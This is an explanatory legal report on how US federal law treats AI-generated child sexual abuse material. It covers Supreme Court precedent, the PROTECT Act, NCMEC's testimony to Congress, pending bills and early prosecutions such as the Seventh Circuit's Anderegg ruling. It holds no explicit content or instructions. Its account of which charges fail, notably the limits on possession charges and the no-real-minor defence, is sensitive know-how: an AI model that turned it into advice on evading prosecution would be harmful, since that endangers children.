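# NCMEC's positions on the legal status of AI-generated child sexual abuse material

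## What did US law say about computer-made abuse images before generative AI?

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is a private US nonprofit to which Congress has assigned public duties. It runs the CyberTipline, to which online platforms must report any apparent child sexual exploitation they know of. The reporting rules, and a section limiting NCMEC's legal liability, are in the same chapter of the U.S. Code (2022) as the main federal child pornography offences. Since 2024 NCMEC has told Congress that child sexual abuse imagery made with generative AI should have the same legal status as any other such imagery.

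Between 1969 and 2003, the Supreme Court and Congress worked out when the government may ban sexual pictures of children, and from 1996 they were arguing specifically about pictures made on computers. The statutes still use the term "child pornography", though most people in the field now prefer "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM). A *morphed image* is a picture of a real, identifiable child altered to look sexually explicit. A *wholly synthetic image*, which the courts call "virtual", depicts no real, identifiable child.

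### Obscenity and child pornography

The First Amendment generally protects pornography. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography*, a guide to the federal law, lists two exceptions: obscenity, and child pornography, which is unprotected even when it is not legally obscene. The two exceptions have different histories and rationales, and most of the later legal difficulty with computer-made images comes from trying to fit them into one or the other.

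Obscenity is the older exception. The test that courts now apply comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), the case of a man who had posted unsolicited brochures for sexually explicit books. A work is obscene only if all of the following are true:

- by the standards of the community, the average person would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (roughly, shameful or morbid) interest in sex;
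- it shows sexual conduct, of a kind that the law in question specifically defines, in a patently offensive way;
- as a whole, it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The obscenity test does not depend on who appears in the picture or whether they are real, so even a drawing can be obscene. But prosecutors must prove every part of the test, and jurors judge the first two parts by their own community's standards. The same picture may therefore be obscene in one place and lawful in another.

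Obscenity law is also hard to apply to material that people keep at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching a man's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking found films in his bedroom, and Georgia convicted him of possessing obscene matter. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It assumed that the films were obscene but held that a state could not make their mere private possession a crime. Georgia had argued that it was protecting the viewer's mind, that such films might lead to sexual violence, and that banning possession helped it enforce its ban on distribution. The Court replied that the state has no business controlling the moral content of a person's thoughts, that there was little evidence of a link to crime, and that ease of enforcement could not outweigh so basic a right. In a footnote, it reserved judgment on laws against possessing other kinds of printed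 or filmed material, for which "compelling reasons" might exist.

Child pornography became a legal category separate from obscenity with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *New York v. Ferber* (1982). Paul Ferber, who owned a Manhattan bookshop, had sold two films of young boys to an undercover police officer. The jury acquitted him on the charges that required obscenity and convicted him on those that did not, so the Court had to decide whether a state may punish the sale of sexual films of children when the films are not obscene.

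The Court held that it may, almost entirely because of how such films are made. A film is a permanent record of what happened to the child, and each new copy makes the injury worse. The people who make the films work in secret, but the people who sell them have to advertise, so shutting down the market may be the only practical way to stop the abuse. The *Miller* test did not suit that purpose, because whether a work appeals to the average viewer's prurient interest has no bearing on whether a child was harmed in making it, and a film with real artistic merit may still be a film of a crime. For child pornography, prosecutors therefore need not show prurient appeal or patent offensiveness, and the jury need not consider the work as a whole.

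The same reasoning limited the category. The Court stated that depictions keep their First Amendment protection if they are not obscene and involve no live performance or photograph of one. It suggested that film-makers could use an adult who looks younger, or a simulation, instead of a child.

Eight years later the Court extended *Ferber* to possession at home. Ohio had made it a crime to possess child pornography, and in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the defendant relied on *Stanley*. The Court distinguished *Stanley* because Georgia had wanted to keep its citizens' minds clean, while Ohio wanted to protect children and destroy the market that exploited them. Ohio's ban also gave people a reason to destroy the copies they had. The Court added that *Stanley* "should not be read too broadly" and that, with the trade now largely underground, a state could attack it at every level of the distribution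 chain. If a picture showed a real child, then, prosecutors did not have to prove it was obscene, and *Stanley* did not protect a defendant who kept it at home.

### The 1996 Act and *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*

Federal law at first stayed within *Ferber* and defined child pornography as images made using actual minors. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 kept that definition and added three more kinds of image. The "appears to be" clause covered any sexually explicit picture whose subject was, or looked like, a minor, however it was made. Another clause covered morphed images. The third covered sexually explicit material promoted or described in a way that conveyed the impression that it showed a minor.

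The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, sued together with the publisher of a book on nudism, a painter of nudes and a photographer. They challenged the "appears to be" and "conveys the impression" clauses but not the one on morphing. In 2001 the U.S. Supreme Court gave NCMEC leave to file a friend-of-the-court brief in the case, *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. By then four federal appeals courts had upheld the Act, but the Ninth Circuit had not. In April 2002 the Supreme Court agreed with the Ninth Circuit and struck down both clauses as overbroad, meaning that they covered too much lawful speech along with whatever they could properly ban.

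Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five of the nine justices, tested the "appears to be" clause against each of the two exceptions. It did not fit *Miller*, because the Act did not require prosecutors to prove any of the three parts of obscenity. A person could go to prison for owning a film with a single explicit scene, whatever the merit of the rest. Kennedy deliberately chose respectable examples of works the Act might cover: a Renaissance painting of a classical myth, *Romeo and Juliet*, and the recent Oscar winners *Traffic* and *American Beauty*.

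The 1996 Act did not fit *Ferber* either, because the law upheld in 1982 dealt with speech that was itself the record of abuse, while the 1996 Act banned speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". Kennedy also used *Ferber*'s reasoning against the government. The earlier Court had defended its ban partly on the ground that artists could use simulation or older actors instead, and Congress had now made that alternative a crime as well. The opinion then rejected the government's remaining arguments that virtual images help offenders to seduce children, whet offenders' appetites, feed the market in real material and make real material harder to prosecute.

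The government also relied on a defence in the 1996 Act, which matters for what Congress did next. It allowed some defendants to escape conviction by proving that the performers were all adults. Kennedy saw "serious constitutional difficulties" in making speakers prove that their own speech was lawful, particularly if they had not made the film and might have no way of finding out who was in it. He did not decide that question because the defence was too narrow in any case. It did not apply to possession or protect people who had made the images entirely on a computer.

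The decision left in place the ban on images of real children, which was not in dispute, and the ordinary obscenity statutes. Kennedy was willing to assume that the apparent age of the people shown affects whether a picture offends community standards, so that a picture of young children might be obscene where a similar one of adults would not. The clause on morphed images also survived, which matters most for the AI cases. The Court remarked that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and so are closer to the images in *Ferber*. But nobody had challenged the clause, and the Court expressly did not consider whether it was valid.

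The four justices outside the majority also left room for Congress to regulate computer-made images. Clarence Thomas agreed that the Act went too far, but wrote that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that any given picture showed a real child. If that happened, he thought, Congress should be free to regulate virtual images through a law with a proper defence or some other narrow limit. Sandra Day O'Connor, joined on this point by William Rehnquist and Antonin Scalia, would have upheld the Act's ban on computer-made images, reading "appears to be" to mean "virtually indistinguishable from".

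### The PROTECT Act of 2003

Congress responded within about a year with the PROTECT Act, which became law on 30 April 2003. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2003) described the bill's purpose as restoring the government's ability to prosecute child pornography offences successfully. The Act redrafted the definition of child pornography to meet the Court's objections and created a separate new offence under obscenity law.

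The definition, in section 2256(8) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, now has three branches. Paragraph (A) covers images whose production involved "the use of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct", which is the *Ferber* category. Paragraph (C), the morphing clause from 1996, covers an image that someone has "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in such conduct. The 2003 Act changed only a punctuation mark in this clause. An identifiable minor is someone whom a viewer could recognise as an actual person by face, likeness or another distinguishing feature. The person must have been a minor when the image was made, or the maker must have used a picture of the person as a minor. Prosecutors do not have to prove who the child is.

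The redrafted paragraph (B) covers digital and computer-generated images of minors in sexually explicit conduct, as well as images "indistinguishable" from those, a term that replaces "appears to be" in the 1996 clause. "Indistinguishable" means that an ordinary viewer would conclude that the picture shows an actual minor, and the definition expressly excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. The Senate committee's version of the bill had put "virtually indistinguishable" in the definition of an identifiable minor, but the enacted law moved the idea to paragraph (B). Congress also wrote a narrower list of conduct for this paragraph, under which the depiction must in general be graphic or, if simulated, lascivious. Paragraph (B) therefore does not cover Renaissance paintings, and very probably does not cover film versions of Shakespeare's plays.

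None of this meets the Court's main objection, because paragraph (B) still does not require obscenity and, taken alone, still covers pictures of children who do not exist. The defence in section 2252A, the part of the U.S. Code that makes it a crime to distribute, receive or possess child pornography, is meant to keep the paragraph constitutional. A defendant may now avoid conviction by proving either that everyone shown was an adult or that the material "was not produced using any actual minor or minors". Unlike the 1996 version, this defence applies to possession as well as distribution, and it covers images made wholly by computer. The defendant must give notice of it at least 14 days before trial. It is not available for morphed images under paragraph (C).

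In effect, the child pornography statute still covers only images of real children, but when an image is photorealistic, the accused must prove that no real child was used. Someone who made the image on his own computer can presumably show how he did it, but someone who downloaded it from a stranger may have no way to show how it was made. Kennedy raised this difficulty in 2002 and left it undecided.

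Congress dropped the "conveys the impression" clause. The Court had objected that a misleading label made a film illegal for every later owner to possess. The replacement, also in section 2252A, punishes anyone who advertises, distributes or solicits material in a way that presents it as an obscene depiction of a minor or as a depiction of an actual minor. In 2008 Congress made it a separate offence to distribute morphed images or produce them with intent to distribute. That offence carries up to 15 years in prison with no minimum, while distributing child pornography under the older provisions carries 5 to 20 years for a first offence.

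The other half of the 2003 reply is section 1466A of the U.S. Code, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. It covers a visual depiction "of any kind", including drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. One subsection deals with producing, distributing and receiving such material, and another with possessing it. A third provides that the minor depicted need not exist, so it is no defence that the maker used no real child. The penalties are still those of the child pornography statute, with 5 to 20 years for a first offence of production, distribution or receipt, and ordinarily up to 10 years for a first offence of possession.

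Section 1466A is only partly an obscenity law, though lawyers often describe it as one. It gives prosecutors two alternatives. Under the first, the picture must depict a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct and must be obscene under the full *Miller* test. Under the second, it must show what is or appears to be a minor in one of a short list of graphic acts, and must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, which is only the last of *Miller*'s three parts. The value requirement addresses Kennedy's worry about serious films. But a picture could lack such value without being obscene. If it also shows no real child, it falls under neither of the exceptions the Court recognised in 2002, so a cautious prosecutor would charge the first alternative.

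Charging someone with possession under section 1466A raises a possible conflict with *Stanley*, which protected a man who kept obscene films at home. A wholly synthetic obscene image resembles those films because the law bans it for what it shows. It also resembles the pictures in *Osborne* because it shows the sexual abuse of a child. But the reasons given in *Osborne* were protecting children and destroying a market that exploits them, and neither clearly applies to a picture that a man made at home, of no real person, and showed to no one. Section 1466A makes no exception for the home. It requires a link to interstate commerce, but using materials that had crossed a state line to make the picture is enough, and a computer would usually seem to qualify. The Supreme Court had not resolved the conflict when generative AI arrived, and the issue arose in *United States v. Anderegg*, one of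 the first federal prosecutions over AI-made images.

On the statutory text as of September 2025, the main kinds of image fall under these provisions:

| Image | Provision | Must it depict a real child? | Must prosecutors prove obscenity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded abuse | § 2252A with § 2256(8)(A) | Yes | No |
| Morphed image | § 2252A with § 2256(8)(C) | Yes, a recognisable one, though prosecutors need not prove who it is | No |
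| Photorealistic wholly synthetic image | § 2252A with § 2256(8)(B) | Not for the charge, but proof that no actual minor was used is a complete defence | No |
| | or § 1466A | No | Yes under the first alternative; under the second, only a graphic act and no serious value |
| Drawing of an imaginary child | § 1466A | No | As in the row above |

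## What has NCMEC asked lawmakers to do?

When NCMEC tells lawmakers that AI-generated CSAM should be clearly illegal, it may mean any of three things:

- making, sharing or keeping the images should be a crime at all;
- the law should also cover AI-made nude pictures of children, most of which fall outside the federal definition of child pornography;
- offenders should face the same penalties, and the children shown should get the same remedies, as when a picture records real abuse.

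In 2024 NCMEC was still asking lawmakers to clarify whether AI-generated CSAM was illegal. By the end of 2025 its leaders had told Congress that existing statutes covered it, and their requests were mainly about nudity, penalties and remedies.

### March 2024: "illegal", but in need of clarification

NCMEC's *Generative AI CSAM is CSAM* (2024), a blog post from 11 March, urged Congress and the states to update their laws "to clarify that GAI CSAM is illegal". In the paragraph before that, NCMEC called the creation and circulation of such images "harmful and illegal". The two statements are compatible, since a legislature can restate an existing rule so that prosecutors don't have to argue the point at trial. But both statements were about all AI images, when federal law already plainly covered morphed pictures of real children and the doubt was about wholly synthetic ones.

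John Shehan, the senior vice-president in charge of NCMEC's work on exploited children, was more cautious before a House subcommittee the next day. In *Testimony of John Shehan*, Shehan (2024) wrote that there was "some uncertainty" about precisely how existing criminal and civil laws would protect children. He expected the first court cases to expose gaps that legislators would have to fill. In particular, he wrote that nobody could be sure whether an AI-made nude image of a child was criminal without other evidence, especially if another minor had made it, or whether the child could sue.

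The transcript of the hearing, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes* (2024), adds little to Shehan's position. In his opening statement, he mentioned the legal uncertainty and asked Congress to make sure that criminal and civil laws applied to AI-generated CSAM and to nude images. No member followed up on this. They asked how the police were responding, why reports were rising and which platforms were the worst, and he answered mostly by criticising AI companies that built no safeguards and reported nothing.

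The legal question went instead to Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies. Szabo told the subcommittee that existing law required a real photograph of abuse, so people who used AI to alter photographs of minors were escaping "the letter of the law". He was wrong about federal law, because the morphing clause had covered such pictures since 1996 and had survived the *Ashcroft* decision, which he cited as the source of the problem. Representative Anna Paulina Luna came closer to the real difficulty when she said the FBI had described trouble prosecuting people over generated images because, technically, no child is hurt in making them.

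State law also matters because states bring many of the prosecutions for child sexual exploitation, as Shehan noted. He wrote that NCMEC was tracking over 38 laws in 24 states relating to AI-generated CSAM. That count dates from March 2024 and is almost certainly too low now, but it may have been too high at the time, because some of the 38 were probably bills. Shehan also wrote that a majority of states were still revising their laws, and Szabo described Wisconsin as one of the leaders even though it had yet to enact its two bills. States are subject to the same First Amendment limits as Congress, so adding wholly synthetic images to a state's definition of child pornography doesn't settle whether the state may punish people for them.

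### What NCMEC means by "CSAM"

In a footnote to his testimony, Shehan said NCMEC uses "CSAM" for images and videos of children that meet the legal definition of child pornography in section 2256(8). This makes the slogan hard to interpret. It is true by definition if "GAI CSAM" means only AI images that meet the statutory definition, but if the term covers AI-made sexual images of children in general, the slogan is false for some of them, including cartoons and most nude pictures.

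In its March 2024 blog post, NCMEC used "GAI CSAM" broadly, as shorthand for "CSAM or sexually exploitative content" involving generative AI. In Shehan's testimony and in later testimony, NCMEC treated sexually exploitative content as a separate category because much of it does not meet the definition of CSAM.

Photorealistic images of children who do not exist meet the definition. But because it is a defence that no actual minor was used, a person can have an image that is CSAM in NCMEC's sense without being guilty of possessing child pornography.

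The wording on NCMEC's policy website, Global Child Exploitation Policy, is more careful. Its short guide, *Briefly*, distinguishes "fully synthetic" images, which show no specific child in danger, from "partial synthetic" ones. It also refers to jurisdictions where AI-generated CSAM "is clearly illegal", which implies that it is not clearly illegal in others.

Even so, the slogan has lasted, and NCMEC's page on generative AI still linked to the blog post in April 2026. In March 2026 another NCMEC vice-president, Staca Shehan, gave the Senate a looser definition of CSAM than John Shehan's. In *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, which is about child trafficking, Shehan (2026) described CSAM as involving the visual depiction of a child under 18 in sexually explicit conduct, without saying whether the child has to be real.

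### 2025: "covered under current laws"

A year after the House hearing, NCMEC's president and chief executive, Michelle DeLaune, testified to a Senate subcommittee in support of the STOP CSAM Act, a bill mainly about the duties of online platforms. In *Testimony of Michelle DeLaune*, DeLaune (2025) observed that explicit AI images of identifiable children had led to cases that prosecutors might bring under section 1466A, the obscenity offence. She wrote that the bill would entitle an identifiable child shown in such an obscene image to mandatory restitution, money the court must order the offender to pay.

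The proposal is needed because the existing rule on mandatory restitution applies to offences in the same chapter of the criminal code as child pornography, while section 1466A is in the chapter on obscenity. A child shown in a morphed image can ordinarily claim mandatory restitution if prosecutors charge the image as child pornography, but not if they charge it as obscene. The proposal would remove this arbitrary difference between victims, but it would not affect wholly synthetic images, which show nobody whom a court could compensate.

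DeLaune also asked Congress to replace the term "child pornography" with "CSAM". A new name would change little if the legal definition stayed the same, and NCMEC follows that definition in its own work. For example, DeLaune said NCMEC had spoken to Meta about a handful of images that broke the company's rules but were not legally child pornography. Meta then stopped reporting them, and she estimated that this had cut CyberTipline reports by up to 200,000.

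NCMEC's firmest statement that AI-generated CSAM is already illegal came after the hearing, in DeLaune's written answers to Senator Peter Welch, who had asked whether prosecutors needed new legislation. In *Questions for the Record from Senator Peter Welch*, DeLaune (2025) wrote that "GAI CSAM is covered under current laws" and that NCMEC expected courts to apply the existing child pornography and obscenity statutes "equally" to real and AI-made depictions. She added that NCMEC was following the first federal prosecutions and would help if they showed that the law needed adjusting.

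DeLaune did not repeat the "some uncertainty" of March 2024, although Congress had not changed the definition of child pornography or section 1466A since then. Part of DeLaune's answer was a prediction about what the courts would do, and it also depended on taking the two sets of statutes together. Together they cover nearly all sexually explicit AI images of children, but prosecutors who rely on obscenity have more to prove. Courts could therefore apply both statutes consistently and still treat a wholly synthetic image more leniently than a recording of abuse.

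NCMEC also became more definite about whether AI companies are covered by Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. In 2024, Shehan left it to Congress and the courts to decide whether AI companies contribute enough to an image to lose that protection. In 2025, DeLaune told Welch that Section 230 does not apply to developers of generative AI, because their products create the content jointly with the user. Her reading is plausible, but it was not settled law.

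The STOP CSAM Act passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in June 2025 but has not become law. In May 2026 the bill tracker LegiList still showed it on the Senate's calendar, where it had been since 26 June 2025. Restitution for children in AI images probably isn't holding it up. The bill would also let victims sue platforms, and DeLaune told Welch that the companies had lobbied extensively over how much a platform must have known to be liable.

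### Nude images and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

DeLaune did see one gap in the criminal law, over nude and "sexually exploitative" images of children, whether real or AI-made. NCMEC's chief legal officer, Yiota Souras, had written in testimony to a House subcommittee on 26 March 2025 that a picture of a nude minor "does not, in most instances," meet the legal definition of CSAM (Souras, 2025, *Testimony of Yiota Souras*). DeLaune told Welch that current law does not cover such images, but Souras's version is more accurate. The statute counts a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals as sexually explicit conduct, so some nude pictures do qualify. Congress could not easily extend the definition to all the others, because the Supreme Court has said that nudity alone is protected expression.

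Much of the concern is about schools. Souras knew of at least 37 cases in which a minor had used a "nudify" app to turn ordinary photographs of classmates into nude ones. She believed many more had gone unreported, partly because the law was unclear. At a New Jersey high school where this had happened, one boy received a one-day suspension. Dorota Mani, the mother of a girl at the school, testified at the 2024 House hearing that people had repeatedly told her nothing could be done.

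Souras also argued that the gap stops the police from intervening early. She cited a July 2024 case in which a platform reported a nude image uploaded by an apparent 15-year-old, with no other information. Twelve days later the same platform sent a chat log in which an adult appeared to be extorting money from the child, and NCMEC urgently referred the case to the police. Souras did not suggest that AI had played any part. Her example supports a wider law on nude images of children, however they are made, which is a different proposal from treating AI-generated CSAM the same as other CSAM.

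NCMEC supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act from its introduction in June 2024, and the Act became law in May 2025. It makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including "digital forgeries" made with AI. If the person is a minor, consent is irrelevant, but prosecutors must prove that the publisher meant to humiliate, harass or otherwise harm the child, or to gratify someone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Platforms must also remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

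This is a real change for a child whose classmates are passing round a fake nude picture of her. Souras said the Act would "criminalize child exploitative imagery" that the law did not yet cover, but the Act is narrower than that. The offence is publishing or threatening to publish, so a boy who makes such a picture and shows it to nobody does not commit it. Publishing a nude image of a child who does not exist is not an offence under the Act either, because it protects identifiable people.

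The Act also gives victims no right to damages, although NCMEC had asked for civil remedies in its 2024 blog post. The DEFIANCE Act, a separate bill, would allow people shown in sexual deepfakes to sue. In May 2026, LegiList showed the bill as "held at the desk" in the House, meaning the House had received it from the Senate but had not sent it to a committee.

### Penalties and the ENFORCE Act

By December 2025, NCMEC was again pointing to a weakness in the law on AI images themselves. Lauren Coffren, by then head of its exploited children division, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that many AI-made images do not meet the strict definition of child pornography and that the ENFORCE Act was needed to address them (Coffren, 2025, *Testimony of Lauren Coffren*).

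Coffren's account is compatible with what DeLaune told Welch in April if the images that fall outside the definition are still illegal under obscenity law. It is much harder to reconcile with the 2024 footnote. If CSAM means images that meet the definition of child pornography, many of the images Coffren was worried about are not CSAM. Her account is closer to the statutes than the slogan is, and it gives Congress a better reason to act, because the ENFORCE Act would change little if AI-generated CSAM were already CSAM in law.

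Four senators introduced the ENFORCE Act in October 2025. The child-safety nonprofit Thorn lists NCMEC among the bill's supporters in *The ENFORCE Act*. In the sponsors' announcement, *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM Passes Senate Unanimously* (Office of Senator John Cornyn, 2025), Cornyn said that outdated laws were "no excuse for letting vile child abusers off the hook", which suggests that people who make AI-generated CSAM currently go free. But the announcement says the bill is meant to ensure that they face the same statutory penalties as people who create or distribute other child pornography, a goal that concerns punishment and assumes a crime already exists.

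For distribution and possession, section 1466A already carries the same prison terms as the child pornography laws, but the rules differ on supervised release, the period after prison in which an offender must obey conditions set by the court. A first offence under section 1466A currently carries at most three years of supervised release. The version of the bill that passed the Senate, U.S. Senate's *S. 3021* (2025), would add section 1466A to a list of offences for which supervised release lasts at least five years and can last for life.

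The difference is larger for people who make the images. Someone who records the abuse of a real child faces 15 to 30 years in prison for a first offence, while someone who produces an obscene image under section 1466A faces 5 to 20. Taken literally, the sponsors' aim would mean giving the maker of a wholly synthetic image the same sentence as someone who filmed the abuse of a real child. A person could think the synthetic image should be a serious crime and still object to equal sentences, which is a good reason to discuss penalties separately from illegality.

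The Senate passed the ENFORCE Act unanimously on 16 December 2025, a week after Coffren testified. The House received it the next day and held it at the desk. LegiScan's tracking page, *Bill Texts*, still listed it as held there in late July 2026. If the House does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

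## How have courts ruled in the first federal prosecutions?

The Justice Department publicly took much the same position as NCMEC at about the same time. In March 2024 the FBI warned in a notice that AI-generated CSAM is illegal. Two months later the deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM" in *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*, a Justice Department press release about Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man. Nicole Argentieri, who ran the department's Criminal Division, added that it would pursue people who possess such material as well as those who make or share it.

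Prosecutors have since won convictions in several cases involving AI images. Their main setback came in August 2026, when a federal appeals court held that the government could not prosecute Anderegg for possessing obscene images at home when the images depicted no real child.

### Cases involving real children

Some of the first defendants had used AI to alter pictures of real children, which the morphing clause has covered since 1996. In November 2023 a federal judge in North Carolina sentenced David Tatum, a child psychiatrist, to 40 years in prison for sexually exploiting a minor and using AI to create child pornography (Department of Justice, *Charlotte Child Psychiatrist Is Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*). Because the sentence covers both crimes, it is a poor guide to how severely courts will punish AI images alone.

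Seth Herrera, a soldier stationed in Alaska, used AI to make images of children he knew. According to the Department of Justice's *Army Soldier Arrested for Using AI to Generate Child Pornography*, prosecutors charged him in August 2024 with transporting, receiving and possessing child pornography, without needing obscenity law. He pleaded guilty in June 2026, and the Department of Justice's *Former Army Soldier Pleads Guilty to Child Exploitation Crimes* lists attempted production of CSAM depicting those children among his offences.

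The law on sexually explicit images of identifiable minors is fairly settled in the lower courts. A memo for the North Dakota Legislature notes that courts have consistently read federal law to cover these images, even when they are altered. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the morphing clause, but a defendant who relied on that would face a long line of contrary decisions.

Other defendants had recordings of real abuse as well as AI-generated images. Anthaney O'Connor pleaded guilty to receiving the real material, according to the Department of Justice's *Alaska Man Who Received Images of Child Pornography and Possessed AI-Generated Images*, and a judge in Alaska sentenced him to 70 months in prison in June 2026. Daniel Broadway got 78 months for possessing CSAM, only some of which was AI-generated, according to the Department of Justice's *Charlotte Man Sentenced To 6 ½ Years*. Defendants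 who face years in prison for recordings of real abuse gain little by arguing that their synthetic images were lawful, so cases like these seldom test the constitutional question.

One of the first federal prosecutions produced a jury verdict in February 2026, when jurors in Ohio found Cody Prater guilty on four counts of receiving and possessing child pornography and obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, some of which he had made with AI. In the Department of Justice's *Repeat sex offender convicted at trial of child pornography crimes*, Jared Murphey of Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency that investigated Prater, said the verdict underscored that there was "no distinction under the law" between CSAM with real victims and AI-generated depictions. But prosecutors had relied on separate laws for child pornography and obscene depictions, and the obscenity law required them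 to prove more.

### The charges against Anderegg

Anderegg's case is a clearer test because the government has conceded that the charged images do not depict an actual child and that it cannot link them to one.

The case began with the CyberTipline. As Judge Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, recounted for the appeals court, Meta reported in October 2023 that an Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-generated CSAM to a minor's account. Police traced the sender's account to Anderegg, whose résumé described him as a software engineer, and searched his home and devices. A grand jury indicted him in May 2024. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2024), the indictment, contains four charges:

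- producing obscene depictions of a minor between 20 October and 28 December 2023;
- distributing such a depiction on 7 October 2023;
- sending obscene matter on the same day to someone he knew to be under 16;
- possessing obscene depictions of a minor between 20 October 2023 and 22 February 2024.

The charge of sending obscene matter to a minor falls under section 1470, which applies to obscene material of any kind. The other three fall under section 1466A, and for each of them prosecutors chose the version of the offence that requires full proof of obscenity. None of the four is a child pornography charge. That was probably unavoidable, since Anderegg would have had a complete defence to such a charge if he could show that he had used no actual minor. Although Monaco insisted that AI-generated CSAM is still CSAM, her department prosecuted Anderegg's images as obscenity.

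Anderegg asked the trial court to dismiss the possession charge under *Stanley v. Georgia*, the 1969 decision protecting a man who kept obscene films at home. The Independent reported that he claimed a right to produce obscene material at home as well as to possess it. In February 2025 the district judge, James Peterson, agreed about possession and dismissed that charge, but he let the other three proceed. The government appealed on 3 March, according to Newser's *Appeal Asks*. The appeal concerned only the possession charge, not the broader question of whether AI-made child pornography is legal.

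### Why the possession charge failed

The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit heard argument in October 2025 and unanimously upheld Peterson's decision on 25 August 2026. In the full opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), Lee first asked whether *Stanley* would protect Anderegg's images if they were ordinary obscenity. He then considered whether they were enough like recordings of real abuse to lose that protection.

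The government argued on two grounds that *Stanley* did not bar the charge. One was interstate commerce. Prosecutors planned to use evidence about Anderegg's computer and the software he had downloaded to prove the interstate link that section 1466A requires. They argued that the charge therefore punished him for using interstate commerce to obtain obscene material, which *Stanley* does not protect.

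Lee accepted that the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to buy it, import it or carry it across a state line. But the government had admitted at oral argument that it would base this charge solely on Anderegg having the material at home, whereas the Supreme Court decisions narrowing *Stanley* had all involved moving or supplying obscene material to some degree. Lee also agreed with Peterson that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The statute includes the interstate element mainly because Congress needs a constitutional basis for creating a federal crime, and the element normally has nothing to do with why the conduct is wrong. This part of the ruling seems right, because nearly every computer has crossed a state line. On the government's theory, Congress could therefore ban almost anyone from keeping obscene material at home,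 and *Stanley* would restrain only the states.

Prosecutors also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material showing adults. They relied on *United States v. Williams* (2008), in which the Supreme Court said the government may ban possession of child pornography but not "the mere possession of obscene material involving adults". Lee thought this sentence simply contrasted child pornography with obscenity, and he declined to parse a judicial opinion as if it were a statute. He also noted that *Stanley* had depended on where the material was, not on what it showed. His reading is fair, but the Supreme Court would have more freedom than he did, because it has never had to decide whether *Stanley* covers obscene images of imaginary children and could rule that it doesn't without overruling any precedent.

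That left *Osborne v. Ohio*, the 1990 decision that allowed states to punish people for keeping child pornography at home. *Osborne* rests on protecting the children in the pictures, and the government had conceded that Anderegg's showed no real children. In a footnote to *Stanley*, the Court had left open the possibility that other "compelling reasons" could justify such a ban, but Lee found that the Supreme Court had already rejected every reason prosecutors gave when it decided *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

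The government answered that the law the Court struck down in 2002 covered pictures that were not obscene, whereas the charge against Anderegg required obscenity. Lee replied only that the justifications were the same, which is a little hasty. The Court had held that those justifications could not support a ban on speech with full First Amendment protection. Obscene speech ordinarily has none, so a weaker justification might be enough. But *Stanley* protects obscene material inside the home, and where it applies, the government again needs compelling reasons. Lee expressed misgivings about following the 2002 decision now that image generators are so much better, but held that a lower court had to.

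### What the ruling covers

Anderegg brought an *as-applied challenge*, a claim that a law is unconstitutional on the facts of one case. He won because, on the facts the government had alleged and conceded, he kept obscene images at home and they depicted no actual child. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*, a summary by a child-protection group, describes the decision in similarly limited terms. Section 1466A remains in force. The ruling does not protect morphed images of real children, and the court had no reason to consider whether images in online storage count as being in the home.

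The decision binds federal trial courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Judges elsewhere may find it persuasive, but neither they nor the state courts in those three states have to follow it. It does not govern Prater's convictions in Ohio, though he or another defendant there could ask the local appeals court to adopt the same reasoning.

Anderegg still faces the production, distribution and transfer charges. The Justice Department put the maximum sentence for all four original charges at 70 years. The remaining three carry up to 50 years, with 20 each for production and distribution and 10 for transfer. A conviction for production or distribution carries a minimum of five years.

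The production charge starts on the same day as the possession charge and probably concerns many of the same images. As things stand, the government may not punish Anderegg for having those images on his laptop, but it may try to imprison him for longer for making them there. The Seventh Circuit did not have to address whether this makes sense, because the government had appealed only the dismissal of the possession charge. If a jury convicts Anderegg of production, he could ask the court to decide whether *Stanley* also protects making an obscene image at home and showing it to nobody.

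### Receipt, distribution and challenges to the whole law

People who download wholly synthetic images, rather than make them, face a different obstacle in *United States v. Whorley* (2008). The Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had received obscene cartoons of children on a computer at a Virginia state employment office. It rejected his arguments that *Stanley* gave him a right to receive them and that section 1466A required a real child. Lee cited *Whorley* with approval and explained the difference as the Fourth Circuit had: *Whorley* was about moving obscene material through channels of commerce, not merely possessing it.

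Together, *Whorley* and *Anderegg* give defendants little protection, because nearly everyone who has such an image either made it or received it, and the government can still charge both acts. *Anderegg* matters most when prosecutors can prove that someone had an image at home but can't prove how or when he got it. Prosecutors also lose a lesser charge to offer in a plea bargain, since possession, unlike production or receipt, has no minimum sentence for a first offender.

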